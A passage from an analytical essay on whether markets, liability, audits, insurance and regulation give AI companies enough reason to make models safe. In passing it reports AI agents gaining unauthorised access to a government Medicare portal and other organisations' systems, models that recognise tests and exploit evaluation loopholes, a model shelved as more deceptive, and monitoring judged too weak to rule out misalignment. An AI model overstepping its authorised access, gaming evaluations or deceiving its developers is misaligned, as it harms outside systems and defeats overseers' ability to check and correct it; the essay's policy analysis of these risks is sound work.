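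Customer demand could hardly have prevented this. A bank can compare the finished models that providers sell, but it can see little of what unfinished or internal ones do. Account rules do not restrain a provider running its own model, and the safeguards on OpenAI's public products did not protect Services Australia.

Outsiders also had to deal with the aftermath. The Australian government ordered departments to urgently review their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). In November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety obligations, refusing independent checks or reporting incidents too slowly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after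 OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports.

Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet examined the case in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The department described OpenAI as constructive after the first contact, but judged the timing and method of that contact inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines.

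Companies may have commercial reasons to report late or not at all. Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* argues, without offering data, that a company that discloses misuse of its product risks its valuation and attracts regulators, while competitors that keep quiet go unpunished. The Medicare case fits this argument only loosely, because searching billions of runs takes time. The search does not explain the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but checking the finding might.

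### What liability law can correct

Liability law raises s by making companies compensate the people they harm. Even imperfect liability can do a lot of good. In the example above, raising the paying parties' share from 4% to 25% cuts the total cost to society from 52 to 25, not far above the minimum of 20. Courts can also award more than the harm done. If only one victim in four wins a case, awards of four times the harm would make the company bear the full cost, provided it could pay them.

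But a claim needs a victim who knows what happened and can show whose model was involved. The pensioner sees only a persuasive letter. Even if the police traced it to a particular chatbot, the provider could say that the swindler did the harm. Similarly, Askell and colleagues argue that a developer of facial recognition may prefer that nobody use its system to suppress political speech, but safeguards may cost more than they bring in if no court can hold the developer responsible for the misuse. They say this is why Microsoft asked for regulation of its own product.

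Compensation also depends on the damage actually done. The Medicare agent caused little direct damage, so a claim would probably have been small, though a similar agent on another system could do far worse. The Australian review suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply if a company's model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not need to show a large loss, but they would have to persuade a court about what counts as reasonable.

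Common practice affects that judgement. A complaint against xAI, cited by Vergnolle, alleges that the company failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails". A de facto standard can gain some legal force against a company that falls below it. Such a standard helps less when the whole industry does too little, but courts don't have to accept common practice as adequate. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for having no working radios, though most of its competitors did not supply them either.

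### Why rivalry makes caution expensive

A provider that wanted to protect outsiders at its own expense would still have to consider its competitors. Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote, argued that competition could lead AI companies to take more risk than they would like. Testing takes money and time. Safety can also reduce performance, as a speed limit does for a self-driving car, or rule out a profitable product.

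Lost time matters most if being first is valuable. The first company to develop a technology may be able to patent it or keep it secret, hire scarce researchers before others do, and win customers who then find it hard to leave. Followers can learn from the leader's research and wait to see what customers and regulators want. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. They say they are analyzing the more pessimistic case, in which the leader has at least a moderate advantage.

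The following yearly profits for two equal providers are invented, but they show the difficulty.

| A provider's profit | If its rival is cautious | If its rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| If it is cautious | 10 | 5 |
| If it rushes | 12 | 8 |

Each provider earns more by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and earn 8 each, although they would earn 10 each if both were cautious. This is a collective action problem like the one among Tsoy's travel agencies, except that here the providers themselves would gain from solving it.

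Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier: trust, large shared gains from caution, little to lose if a rival cheats, little to gain from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone rushes. Changing the table shows that a provider can cooperate with less trust when it would lose less by misjudging its rival. If rushing against a cautious rival earned 9 instead of 12, a provider would prefer to be cautious whenever it was at least 75% sure that its rival would be too. If being the only cautious provider also earned 7 instead of 5, the provider would need to be only 50% sure.

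A company far ahead of its rivals can spend time on safety, while one only weeks ahead may not be able to. Safety testing has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A provider that wants reliable results may have to test for longer while its rivals continue development. PM&C assumed that the market rewards companies for developing more capable systems quickly, and concluded that regulation should make the incentives for safety equally strong.

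### What providers have done under pressure

Rivalry leaves companies some room for caution. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 that describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. These frameworks are mostly voluntary, so the companies can change them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as likewise making a slowdown conditional on the rest of the industry. Such conditions are sensible for a company that fears being the only cautious one, but they also mean that one careless competitor could lead several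 companies to loosen their commitments at once.

In September 2026, however, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, without waiting for anyone else to act, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI was competing hard with Anthropic for business customers at the time, so the delay probably hurt it commercially.

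The delay is a weaker test of whether OpenAI would protect outsiders against its customers' wishes, because customers and outsiders had the same interest in it. A bank does not want an agent that deceives it or goes beyond its instructions. The case for the market relies on this overlap of interests, which seems to have been real here, because an agent that stays within its task is also less likely to break into a government portal. The delay was also short, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November.

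On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Both men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). If competitors kept to these limits, a cautious company would no longer risk falling behind alone.

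The agreement would need a measure that each company could trust the others to report honestly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well.

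Kaplan's objection concerns the need for trust. A company that could make its models more capable without showing it in the agreed figure could rush while appearing cautious, and its rivals would know this. However, Anthropic gave up some secrecy by publishing the figures, which gave OpenAI slightly more information. So far the two companies have exchanged proposals and data but no binding promises.

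### How far reputation reaches

Companies usually compete for many years, which gives them a stronger reason for caution than they would have in a single round of the game. Suppose each provider in the table stays cautious until the other rushes, and then rushes every year. The first to rush gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. It loses overall if it values a given amount of profit next year at more than half the same amount this year, as most established companies would.

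Askell and colleagues make the same argument about customers and regulators. A company that expects to deal with them for a long time has reason to protect its reputation, because an unsafe product can reduce its sales and lead to lawsuits or stricter rules. Askell and colleagues add that the people who run and work for AI companies care about more than profit, and that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can make them behave that way.

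Reputational pressure works best when harm is visible, people can trace it to one company, and somebody the company needs is angry about it. An invented refund rule meets all three conditions. The Grok images did too, but only after Grok had made a large number of them, and the commercial penalty does not seem to have lasted. In October 2026, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) was gaining business customers quickly, according to Ramp's data. It might have grown faster without the scandal, but firms were evidently still willing to buy its products.

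Some harms never threaten a provider's reputation because people don't connect them to its model. The public knows about the Medicare breach because OpenAI eventually reported it. A pensioner who loses her savings to a well-written scam letter cannot tell which model wrote it, and nobody blames a chatbot when its user fails to apologise to a friend. Repeated competition also helps little, since a provider cannot respond to a rival's carelessness if it never sees it.

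A catastrophe would be visible, and investigators might trace it to a single model, so fear of bad publicity gives a company a strong reason to prevent one. But a company can lose no more than its assets are worth, including its reputation. If they are worth 50 in total, the company will treat a disaster that costs society 500 as a loss of only 50 when it makes decisions.

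## When buyers cannot see how safe a model is

A travel agency that wants a safe model for its own protection still has to find out which model is safe, and Tsoy's game assumed it could. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to show what can happen to a market when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones.

### Akerlof's argument

Suppose half the models on the market are safe and half are unsafe. A safe model is worth 100 to a buyer and costs its supplier 80, while an unsafe one is worth 40 and costs 30. If buyers could tell them apart, both kinds would sell, at different prices.

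Buyers who can't tell safe models from unsafe ones will offer only the average value, 70. A supplier of safe models would lose 10 on each sale at that price, so it leaves the market. Buyers then realise that only unsafe models remain and offer no more than 40. They can no longer buy a safe model, even though they were willing to pay what one costs and nobody lied to them.

If at least two-thirds of models were safe, the average value would be 80 or more and safe suppliers could stay in the market. But unlike a car dealer, who has to sell the cars already on the lot, a provider decides how safe to make its model. If safety doesn't affect the price, a provider saves 50 on each sale by choosing the unsafe version, so the share of safe models is unlikely to stay that high.

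A safe supplier could try to show that its model is safe by promising to pay for failures. In the example, an unsafe model causes its buyer 60 more in losses than a safe one. If suppliers cover those losses, an unsafe model costs its supplier 90 in total and a safe one still costs 80, so the safe supplier can undercut its rival. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that some AI suppliers already promise to cover customers' losses without limit to keep up sales.

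Such a promise works only if buyers notice the losses. If they notice and claim for only half, the unsafe model costs its supplier 60, so that supplier can make the same promise and still charge less than the supplier of the safe model. The promise also doesn't cover people who never bought the model.

### Failures that buyers never notice

A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after using it. A driver who pays for a new gearbox, for example, may never learn whether the old one needed replacing. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) argue in *AI as a Credence Good* that buyers cannot fully judge much of AI's quality either. A fluent answer can contain invented citations, and a program written by a model may fail only in unusual cases.

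Safety is especially hard to judge because serious failures are rare. Suppose one model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations and another once in 100,000. An agency that tries each model in 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answer from the worse model and a 99% chance of seeing none from the better one. It would probably conclude they are equally safe. It would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one dangerous answer from the better model.

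Providers can miss rare failures in their own models too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that were left connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

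Safety is even harder for buyers to judge when models can recognise tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may do this more often than the company believes. Ajeya Cotra of METR says it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the published alignment tests (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). An agency can avoid some of these problems by running its own trial, but the results may no longer apply if the provider updates the model the following month.

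### A certificate that few buyers understand

Zhang and colleagues model a market in which two providers each choose between a basic model and a more reliable one. The reliable model costs more to develop and run, and it answers more slowly. Its provider can pay for certification, such as an outside audit or a standardised report. The certificate is always accurate, but only some buyers understand it. The rest mostly judge by price and speed.

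The average buyer sees the reliable model's advantage as

Δ = λv − ℓ

where v is what its reliability is worth to a buyer, λ is the share of buyers who understand this, and ℓ is the inconvenience of slower answers. If only one provider offers the reliable model, its profit per buyer in the market, before the cost of developing the model, is

(3t + Δ − c)²/(18t) − kx²/2

Here c is the extra cost of serving each customer, x is the amount of certification, and k determines how expensive certification is. The value t measures how strongly buyers prefer one provider for other reasons, such as familiarity.

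In this invented example, there are 100 buyers, v = 12, ℓ = 1, c = 3 and t = 10. When both providers sell basic models, each earns 500. The reliable model's benefit to each buyer exceeds its extra running cost and delay by 8. But if only 20 buyers understand this, the average buyer sees an advantage of 1.4, which is less than the extra running cost of 3. A provider that switched to the reliable model while its rival did not would earn 448, even if the model cost nothing to develop.

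Certification helps, but the provider has to pay for it. Suppose each unit of x lets another 10 buyers understand the difference, and k is 0.1. The provider earns most by raising the number who understand from 20 to 65, which costs about 102. It can then charge 14.27 while its rival charges 8.73, sell to 56 of the 100 buyers, and earn 533 after paying for certification. This is only 33 more than it earned with the basic model, so it won't develop the reliable one if doing so costs more than 33.

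Buyers and providers together would gain about 345 from having one reliable model on the market, after subtracting the cost of certification but not of development. If development cost 150, they would be 195 better off, yet neither provider would develop the model. A provider that did would lose out, because many buyers who would benefit from reliability don't know that they would and won't pay for it. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

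| Cost of developing the reliable model | If 20 of 100 buyers understand it without certification | If 40 of 100 do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Both providers sell it | Both providers sell it |
| 100 | Both or neither | Both providers sell it |
| 150 | Neither | Both or neither |

"Both or neither" means that each provider's best choice depends on the other's. Neither gains by being the first to offer a reliable model, but once both offer one, a provider that went back to the basic model would lose too many customers. With other values, one provider can sell a reliable model at a premium while its rival sells the basic one for less.

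High-quality models therefore stay on the market when reliability is worth a lot, adds little cost or delay, and enough buyers can recognise it. Disclosure fails when too few buyers understand it, even if it is accurate. An agency that can't interpret a long technical report will still choose by price.

Under an older, more optimistic theory of disclosure, the safest supplier publishes its results, the next safest does the same to avoid being confused with worse ones, and so on until only the worst has a reason to keep quiet. Buyers can then treat silence as a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues leave this reasoning out of their model because they doubt that most buyers can interpret what companies disclose. Zou's survey somewhat supports this doubt, since most users did not know how their assistant used their conversations.

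Liability doesn't depend on what buyers understand. If the law made a provider pay 3 more per customer for the failures of a basic model, both providers in the example would sell the reliable one even if it cost 150 to develop and only 20 buyers understood it. But liability covers only failures that somebody can trace and prove.

### What companies say about themselves

Company safety reports contain information that customers could get nowhere else. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against bioweapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded a judgement it had made in February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). An admission like this makes a report more believable, because a company has little to gain by inventing it. But a customer can't tell whether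 a competitor that reports no such gap had none or didn't look, so the more candid company may lose the sale.

Published evidence can also be too weak to support a developer's safety claim. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

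METR reached a similar verdict in October on the August report's section about misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

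This can reassure a customer only for a short time. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, its safety doesn't show that the next, more capable one will be safe. The August report covered models as they stood in mid-July. METR published its review on 20 October, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 less than three weeks later. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

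Cotra thinks most companies' safety claims are too general to verify or disprove. She argues that outside investigators should first produce more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so readers can form their own views. This would help experts directly, but an agency would benefit only if some experts turned the evidence into advice it could use.

Actions that cost a company money can be more convincing than its reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a defence in which Amodei lists steps that were expensive for the company, including strict biological safeguards and support for a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced the company to act in several cases. Such sacrifices are evidence of a company's priorities, but a company that cares a great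 deal about safety can still fail to notice that a classifier is off.

### Benchmarks and independent ratings

A public test result is easier to compare than a long report, but an inaccurate test may be of little use. Suppose a test labels every model in Akerlof's market "safe" or "unsafe" and is right 70% of the time. A model labeled "safe" is then worth 82 to buyers on average, so a safe supplier with that label can sell at a profit of 2. If the test were right less than two-thirds of the time, buyers would offer less than 80 for a model labeled "safe", and safe suppliers would leave again.

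Even at 70%, the label rewards the supplier of an unsafe model more than the supplier of a safe one. An unsafe model that passes also sells for 82 but costs only 30, so its supplier earns 52 instead of 10. This gives suppliers a strong reason to train models for the test. Tomei and colleagues cite research that documented 43 questionable practices developers use to make AI systems look better on benchmarks than they are.

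Independent raters can make cheating harder by keeping their prompts secret, as MLCommons does with half of its set. They can also test what a company would prefer to leave out, as FAR.AI did when it compared the cost of jailbreaking leading models. But a rater with access only to the public product sees no more than a skilled customer with a lot of time. It could not have discovered that contractors were using a model without its bioweapon classifiers, or that an internal agent had broken into a Medicare portal.

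### Auditors inside the company

An auditor can examine such things if the company gives it access. Tomei and colleagues see audits as a way to check a company's claims without publishing its secrets. Their example is the video-call company Zoom, which came under scrutiny for weak encryption when its use surged during the pandemic. Zoom hired security firms to inspect its software and then introduced end-to-end encryption.

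Zoom's auditors knew what good encryption looked like, but Cotra points out that auditors of AI models have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. They also depend on what the company shows them. METR's October review of the misalignment section relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part of it. METR says that its conclusions did not change and that Anthropic redacted nothing.

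Access has since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to the Japanese-language news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

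Anthropic can still remove confidential information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and published a table describing what it could and could not discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing and roughly how much it matters.

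In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who runs Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full document because the information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". This is a fair reason, because publishing research methods could speed up the race that puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. But if a parliamentary committee can't see the evidence, an agency choosing a chatbot certainly can't, so both have to trust METR.

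Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges says that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

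METR's reviews are some evidence against the first objection, because an overly friendly auditor would be unlikely to have called its host's report "far from adequate". They don't answer the last objection. METR has also worked with several companies at once, which makes it less dependent on any of them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. All four took part voluntarily, so a company with more to hide could have declined.

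Audits of this kind also focus on catastrophic risks from a few leading developers. The agency can learn little from them about whether a model will invent refund rules, and they don't cover the many developers whose models it could download.

### Insurance

An insurer has a reason to find out how safe a model is, because it pays if it guesses wrong. Tomei and colleagues describe how owners of commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas responded to higher premiums by fitting new roofs and making other improvements. Cyber insurers charge less for good security and refuse some firms with poor security. An agency would not have to understand a safety report if choosing a safer model lowered its premium.

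To set such a premium, the insurer needs to know how often models fail, what the failures cost and whether many customers will claim at once. Simultaneous claims are a particular problem for AI because so many products are built on the same few models.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agencies, each with a 1% chance of losing 100 in a year. If their failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay 1,000 a year and will almost never pay more than 2,000. If all the agencies use one model and fail together, it still expects to pay 1,000 a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 100,000 in the other. It would then need 50 times as much money in reserve as when failures are independent.

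Some insurers may prefer to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion makes the risk visible to a business customer, which then has to bear it, buy separate cover or ask its provider for a guarantee. But it doesn't help the customer tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

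Specialist insurance could do more. In 2025 the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that links outside testing to insurance. Whoever approves a product under an insurance standard has more reason to be strict than someone issuing an ordinary certificate, because they may have to pay if the product is bad. That reason disappears if the policy excludes the most serious failures or caps payment at a low amount.

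Tomei and colleagues suggest that insurers could pass very large losses to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors receive interest on these bonds but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. It is difficult to define the disaster in advance so that a bond pays when losses are high and doesn't pay when they are low.

Insurance premiums also don't reflect harm that nobody claims for, such as a pensioner's loss to a scam letter she can't trace.

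### Large buyers

A large buyer can demand information that a small one can't. Tomei and colleagues give the example of the US military, which has a yearly budget of $916 billion and already sets security and reporting requirements for suppliers in its purchasing rules. NASA's strict requirements for the Apollo programme also led contractors to develop more reliable technology, which civilian industries later used. A government could refuse to buy any model without certain test results, and smaller customers could then rely on its purchasing decisions.

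Buyers have to turn safety into measurable requirements, and a contract that requires a reliable audit achieves little if no one knows how to do one. In *Assuring growth*, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) urged the British government to include AI safety and security standards in its purchasing. They cited a forecast that the market for tools to test and manage AI risks would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, but acknowledged that most of these tools did not yet exist at scale.

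Purchasing rules also follow the buyer's priorities, and the Pentagon used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions. Strict rules can shut out small suppliers that cannot afford the paperwork, as Tomei and colleagues concede. And a provider may meet the requirements only in the version it sells to the government.

### Investors

Investors can question a company's managers before they put money in, and they lose money if a hidden problem later becomes expensive. Tomei and colleagues describe an investment's value to an investor as

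E(X) − λσ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how much the return could vary, and λ (unrelated to the share of buyers in the earlier model) measures how much the investor dislikes that variation.

Suppose a careful AI company has an expected return of 10 and a variation of 4, while a reckless one has an expected return of 12 and a variation of 10. An investor whose dislike of risk, λ, is 0.5 values the careful company at 8 and the reckless one at 7. If λ falls to 0.2 during a boom, the investor values the careful company at 9.2 and the reckless one at 10, and so switches to the reckless one. Tomei and colleagues warn that investors underestimate both their dislike of risk and the risk itself when enthusiasm for AI is high, which is when companies raise the most money.

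Even a cautious investor needs to know σ(X). Tomei and colleagues propose standardised disclosures about how companies develop and use AI, so that investors, insurers and buyers can compare them without being experts. A company that sells shares to the public already has to publish a lot, as Anthropic did in its stock-market filing. But information about profits and lawsuits doesn't show how a model will behave, and METR struggled to judge this even with far better access.

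Investors may also wait for a disaster before they press for change. Tomei and colleagues cite BP, whose 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico cost it $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements and at one point cut its market value by 55%. Investors then demanded fuller disclosure and better safety. Their pressure may have helped prevent another spill, but it came after some 4.9 million barrels of oil had reached the sea.

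BP's investors also had a reason to act because BP had to pay for the harm it caused. In the formula, E(X) is the investor's return, so it leaves out harm to other people unless the company has to pay for it. If a swindler uses a model to defraud a pensioner, E(X) includes the revenue from the swindler's subscription but not the pensioner's losses.

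## What happens when the law sets a safety floor

Customers and investors have little reason to pay for the pensioner's protection, but a law can require it by setting a safety floor, a minimum level of safety for firms to meet. Lawmakers then have to decide which firms must meet it, and in some economic models the wrong choice can make products less safe.

### A floor that lowers safety

In the simplest example that Laufer and colleagues give, a provider and then a downstream firm, here a travel agency, add safety to a model. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The finished product earns revenue equal to its total safety, and here the two firms split that revenue evenly. If the provider adds p and total safety is s, their profits are

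Provider: s/2 − p²

Agency: s/2 − (s − p)²

Each firm keeps adding safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Both reach that point at 0.25, so total safety is 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 on safety and keeps 0.1875.

Suppose a law requires the agency's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is below its current level. The provider can then add no safety and leave the agency to meet the requirement alone. The agency spends 0.2401 to reach 0.49, receives 0.245 and keeps 0.0049, which is just enough to stay in business. The provider receives 0.245 without spending anything, so its profit rises while safety falls to 0.49.

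Without the law, the provider would lose money by doing this, because the agency would still add only 0.25 and the provider's half of the revenue would be 0.125. The floor guarantees that the agency will add more.

A floor of 0.49 reduces safety only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49, but a lower floor can reduce it further. By the same arithmetic, the provider stops investing at any floor between 0.375 and 0.5, so a floor of 0.4 reduces safety to 0.4. A floor of 0.3 has no effect, because the provider would earn only 0.15 (half of 0.3) if it stopped investing, less than the 0.1875 it already earns.

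The even split affects which firm adds the safety. In their proof, Laufer and colleagues instead let the firms agree on a new split once they know about the floor. The provider then takes about 88% of the revenue and adds 0.245, the agency adds the other 0.245 and makes no profit, and safety is again 0.49. They also prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak floor on the downstream firm alone will lower safety whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. In another of their examples, with one provider and three downstream firms in different trades, such a floor made two of the three products less safe.

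### Floors on both firms

Laufer and colleagues get a much better result with a safety floor of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the agency's finished product. The table compares this with the other cases. The rows for a floor of 1 on the agency alone and a floor of 0.5 on the provider alone come from applying their formulas to the same example.

| Floor | Provider adds | Agency adds | Total safety | Provider's profit | Agency's profit |
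|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 on the agency | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 on the agency | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the provider | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 on the provider, 1 on the agency | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With floors on both, each firm receives 0.5 and spends 0.25. Safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without any rules.

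The firms would not reach the same result by promising each other to add 0.5 each. Once the provider has added 0.5, the agency would earn 0.25 by keeping its promise and 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. It would therefore break the promise, leaving the provider with 0.125. The provider can foresee this, so it also adds only 0.25. Both firms add too little because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets half of what that work earns.

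Laufer and colleagues describe the law as a commitment device because it lets each firm rely on the other to meet the safety floor. They suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation. A contract could do the same if a court could tell whether each firm had reached the promised level, but a regulator would also have to be able to tell this to enforce the law.

A floor of 1 on the agency alone also brings safety to 1, but the provider does only enough to keep the agency from giving up, and it takes all the profit. A small firm facing such a rule would have reason to object even if it wanted safer products.

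In this example customers pay for all the safety they get, and nobody outside the market suffers. To protect outsiders, lawmakers might want more safety than the firms would choose together. With floors of 0.75 for the provider and 1.5 for the finished product, each firm would still earn 0.1875, the same as without rules, and the product would be three times as safe. At a total safety level of 2 neither firm would earn anything, and above that there would be no product.

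### Why another model finds no such danger

In Tsoy's game, a legal minimum never makes the finished product less safe, whether it applies to the provider or the agencies. A minimum for the agencies' chatbots has no effect if the chatbots would exceed it anyway. With the same invented values as before, total safety with eighty agencies is 12.6, all of it from the provider's 159 training examples. If the law required 15, the provider would collect 225 examples. This would lower its profit by about 15, but staying at 159 would lower it by about 45, because each agency would have to make up the difference itself and would pay less for the model.

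With only forty agencies and a floor of 12, the provider would stay at 100 examples and each agency would add 2 of its own to meet the floor.

A safety floor for the provider can save money without making the chatbots safer. The four agencies would have been better off if the provider had collected 4 examples instead of 1, but the provider would have been worse off. A law could require the provider to collect 4. Each agency would then collect 8 examples instead of 9, total safety would stay at 10, and the agencies together would save more than the provider's extra cost. To raise total safety above 10, the law would have to require more than 100 examples from the provider.

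A strict floor can drive the provider out of the market, especially when the product is less useful. Suppose a chatbot that never made mistakes would save each of the eighty agencies 100. The provider could then make a profit under any floor on the finished chatbots up to about 109. If a perfect chatbot would save each agency only 30, a floor of 38 would drive the provider out.

Tsoy also considers subsidies, which raise safety without cutting profits but cost public money. They should go to whoever is doing the safety work. If the state paid half the cost of examples for four agencies, total safety would rise from 10 to 14.1. With eighty agencies, the provider does all the safety work, and paying half of its costs would raise total safety from 12.6 to 15.9.

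The two models predict different effects for weak floors partly because their agencies respond differently when the provider does less. Tsoy's agency aims for a certain total and makes up any shortfall, with or without a law, so a weak floor gives the provider no new way to leave work to the agency. The agency in Laufer and colleagues' example adds 0.25 whatever the provider has done, until a law forces it to add more.

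This difference comes from the assumptions about costs and benefits. In Tsoy's game, every example costs the same but prevents fewer accidents than the last, so there is a natural stopping point. Laufer and colleagues assume that each unit of safety a firm adds earns the same revenue but costs more than the last unit that firm added.

When the firms agree on a price also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' paper, they decide how to split the revenue before anyone invests, so a provider that does nothing still gets its share. In Tsoy's paper, they negotiate the fee after the provider has invested, so the provider gets less if it has left the agency with a large compliance bill.

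Real prices resemble those in both models. A published per-token price doesn't fall because one customer has to spend more on compliance, but providers revise their prices when they release new models, and large customers negotiate. Neither paper tests its predictions on real firms. The models disagree only about a weak floor that binds downstream firms alone, so lawmakers don't need to settle the dispute if the floor also binds the provider.

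Both papers assume that a regulator can measure safety and punish every firm that falls short. METR could not measure it confidently even with unusual access to Anthropic, so a real floor will be less exact than these numbers.

### What Europe and California require

The EU's AI Act has imposed disclosure and paperwork duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. All providers must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also write technical documentation and give downstream firms the information they need, although most open-weight models are exempt from these last two requirements.

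The Act goes further for models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of these models must test them, assess and mitigate the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Mitigating risks requires controls, but the Act doesn't specify which controls or how well they must work. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code singles out four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Even under the code, providers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

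A travel agency that adapts a model slightly doesn't take on these duties. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, a firm that modifies a model normally counts as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Other parts of the Act bind firms that build or use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring. In those cases the EU regulates both the model's original provider and the firms that build on it or use it, but travel booking isn't a sensitive purpose.

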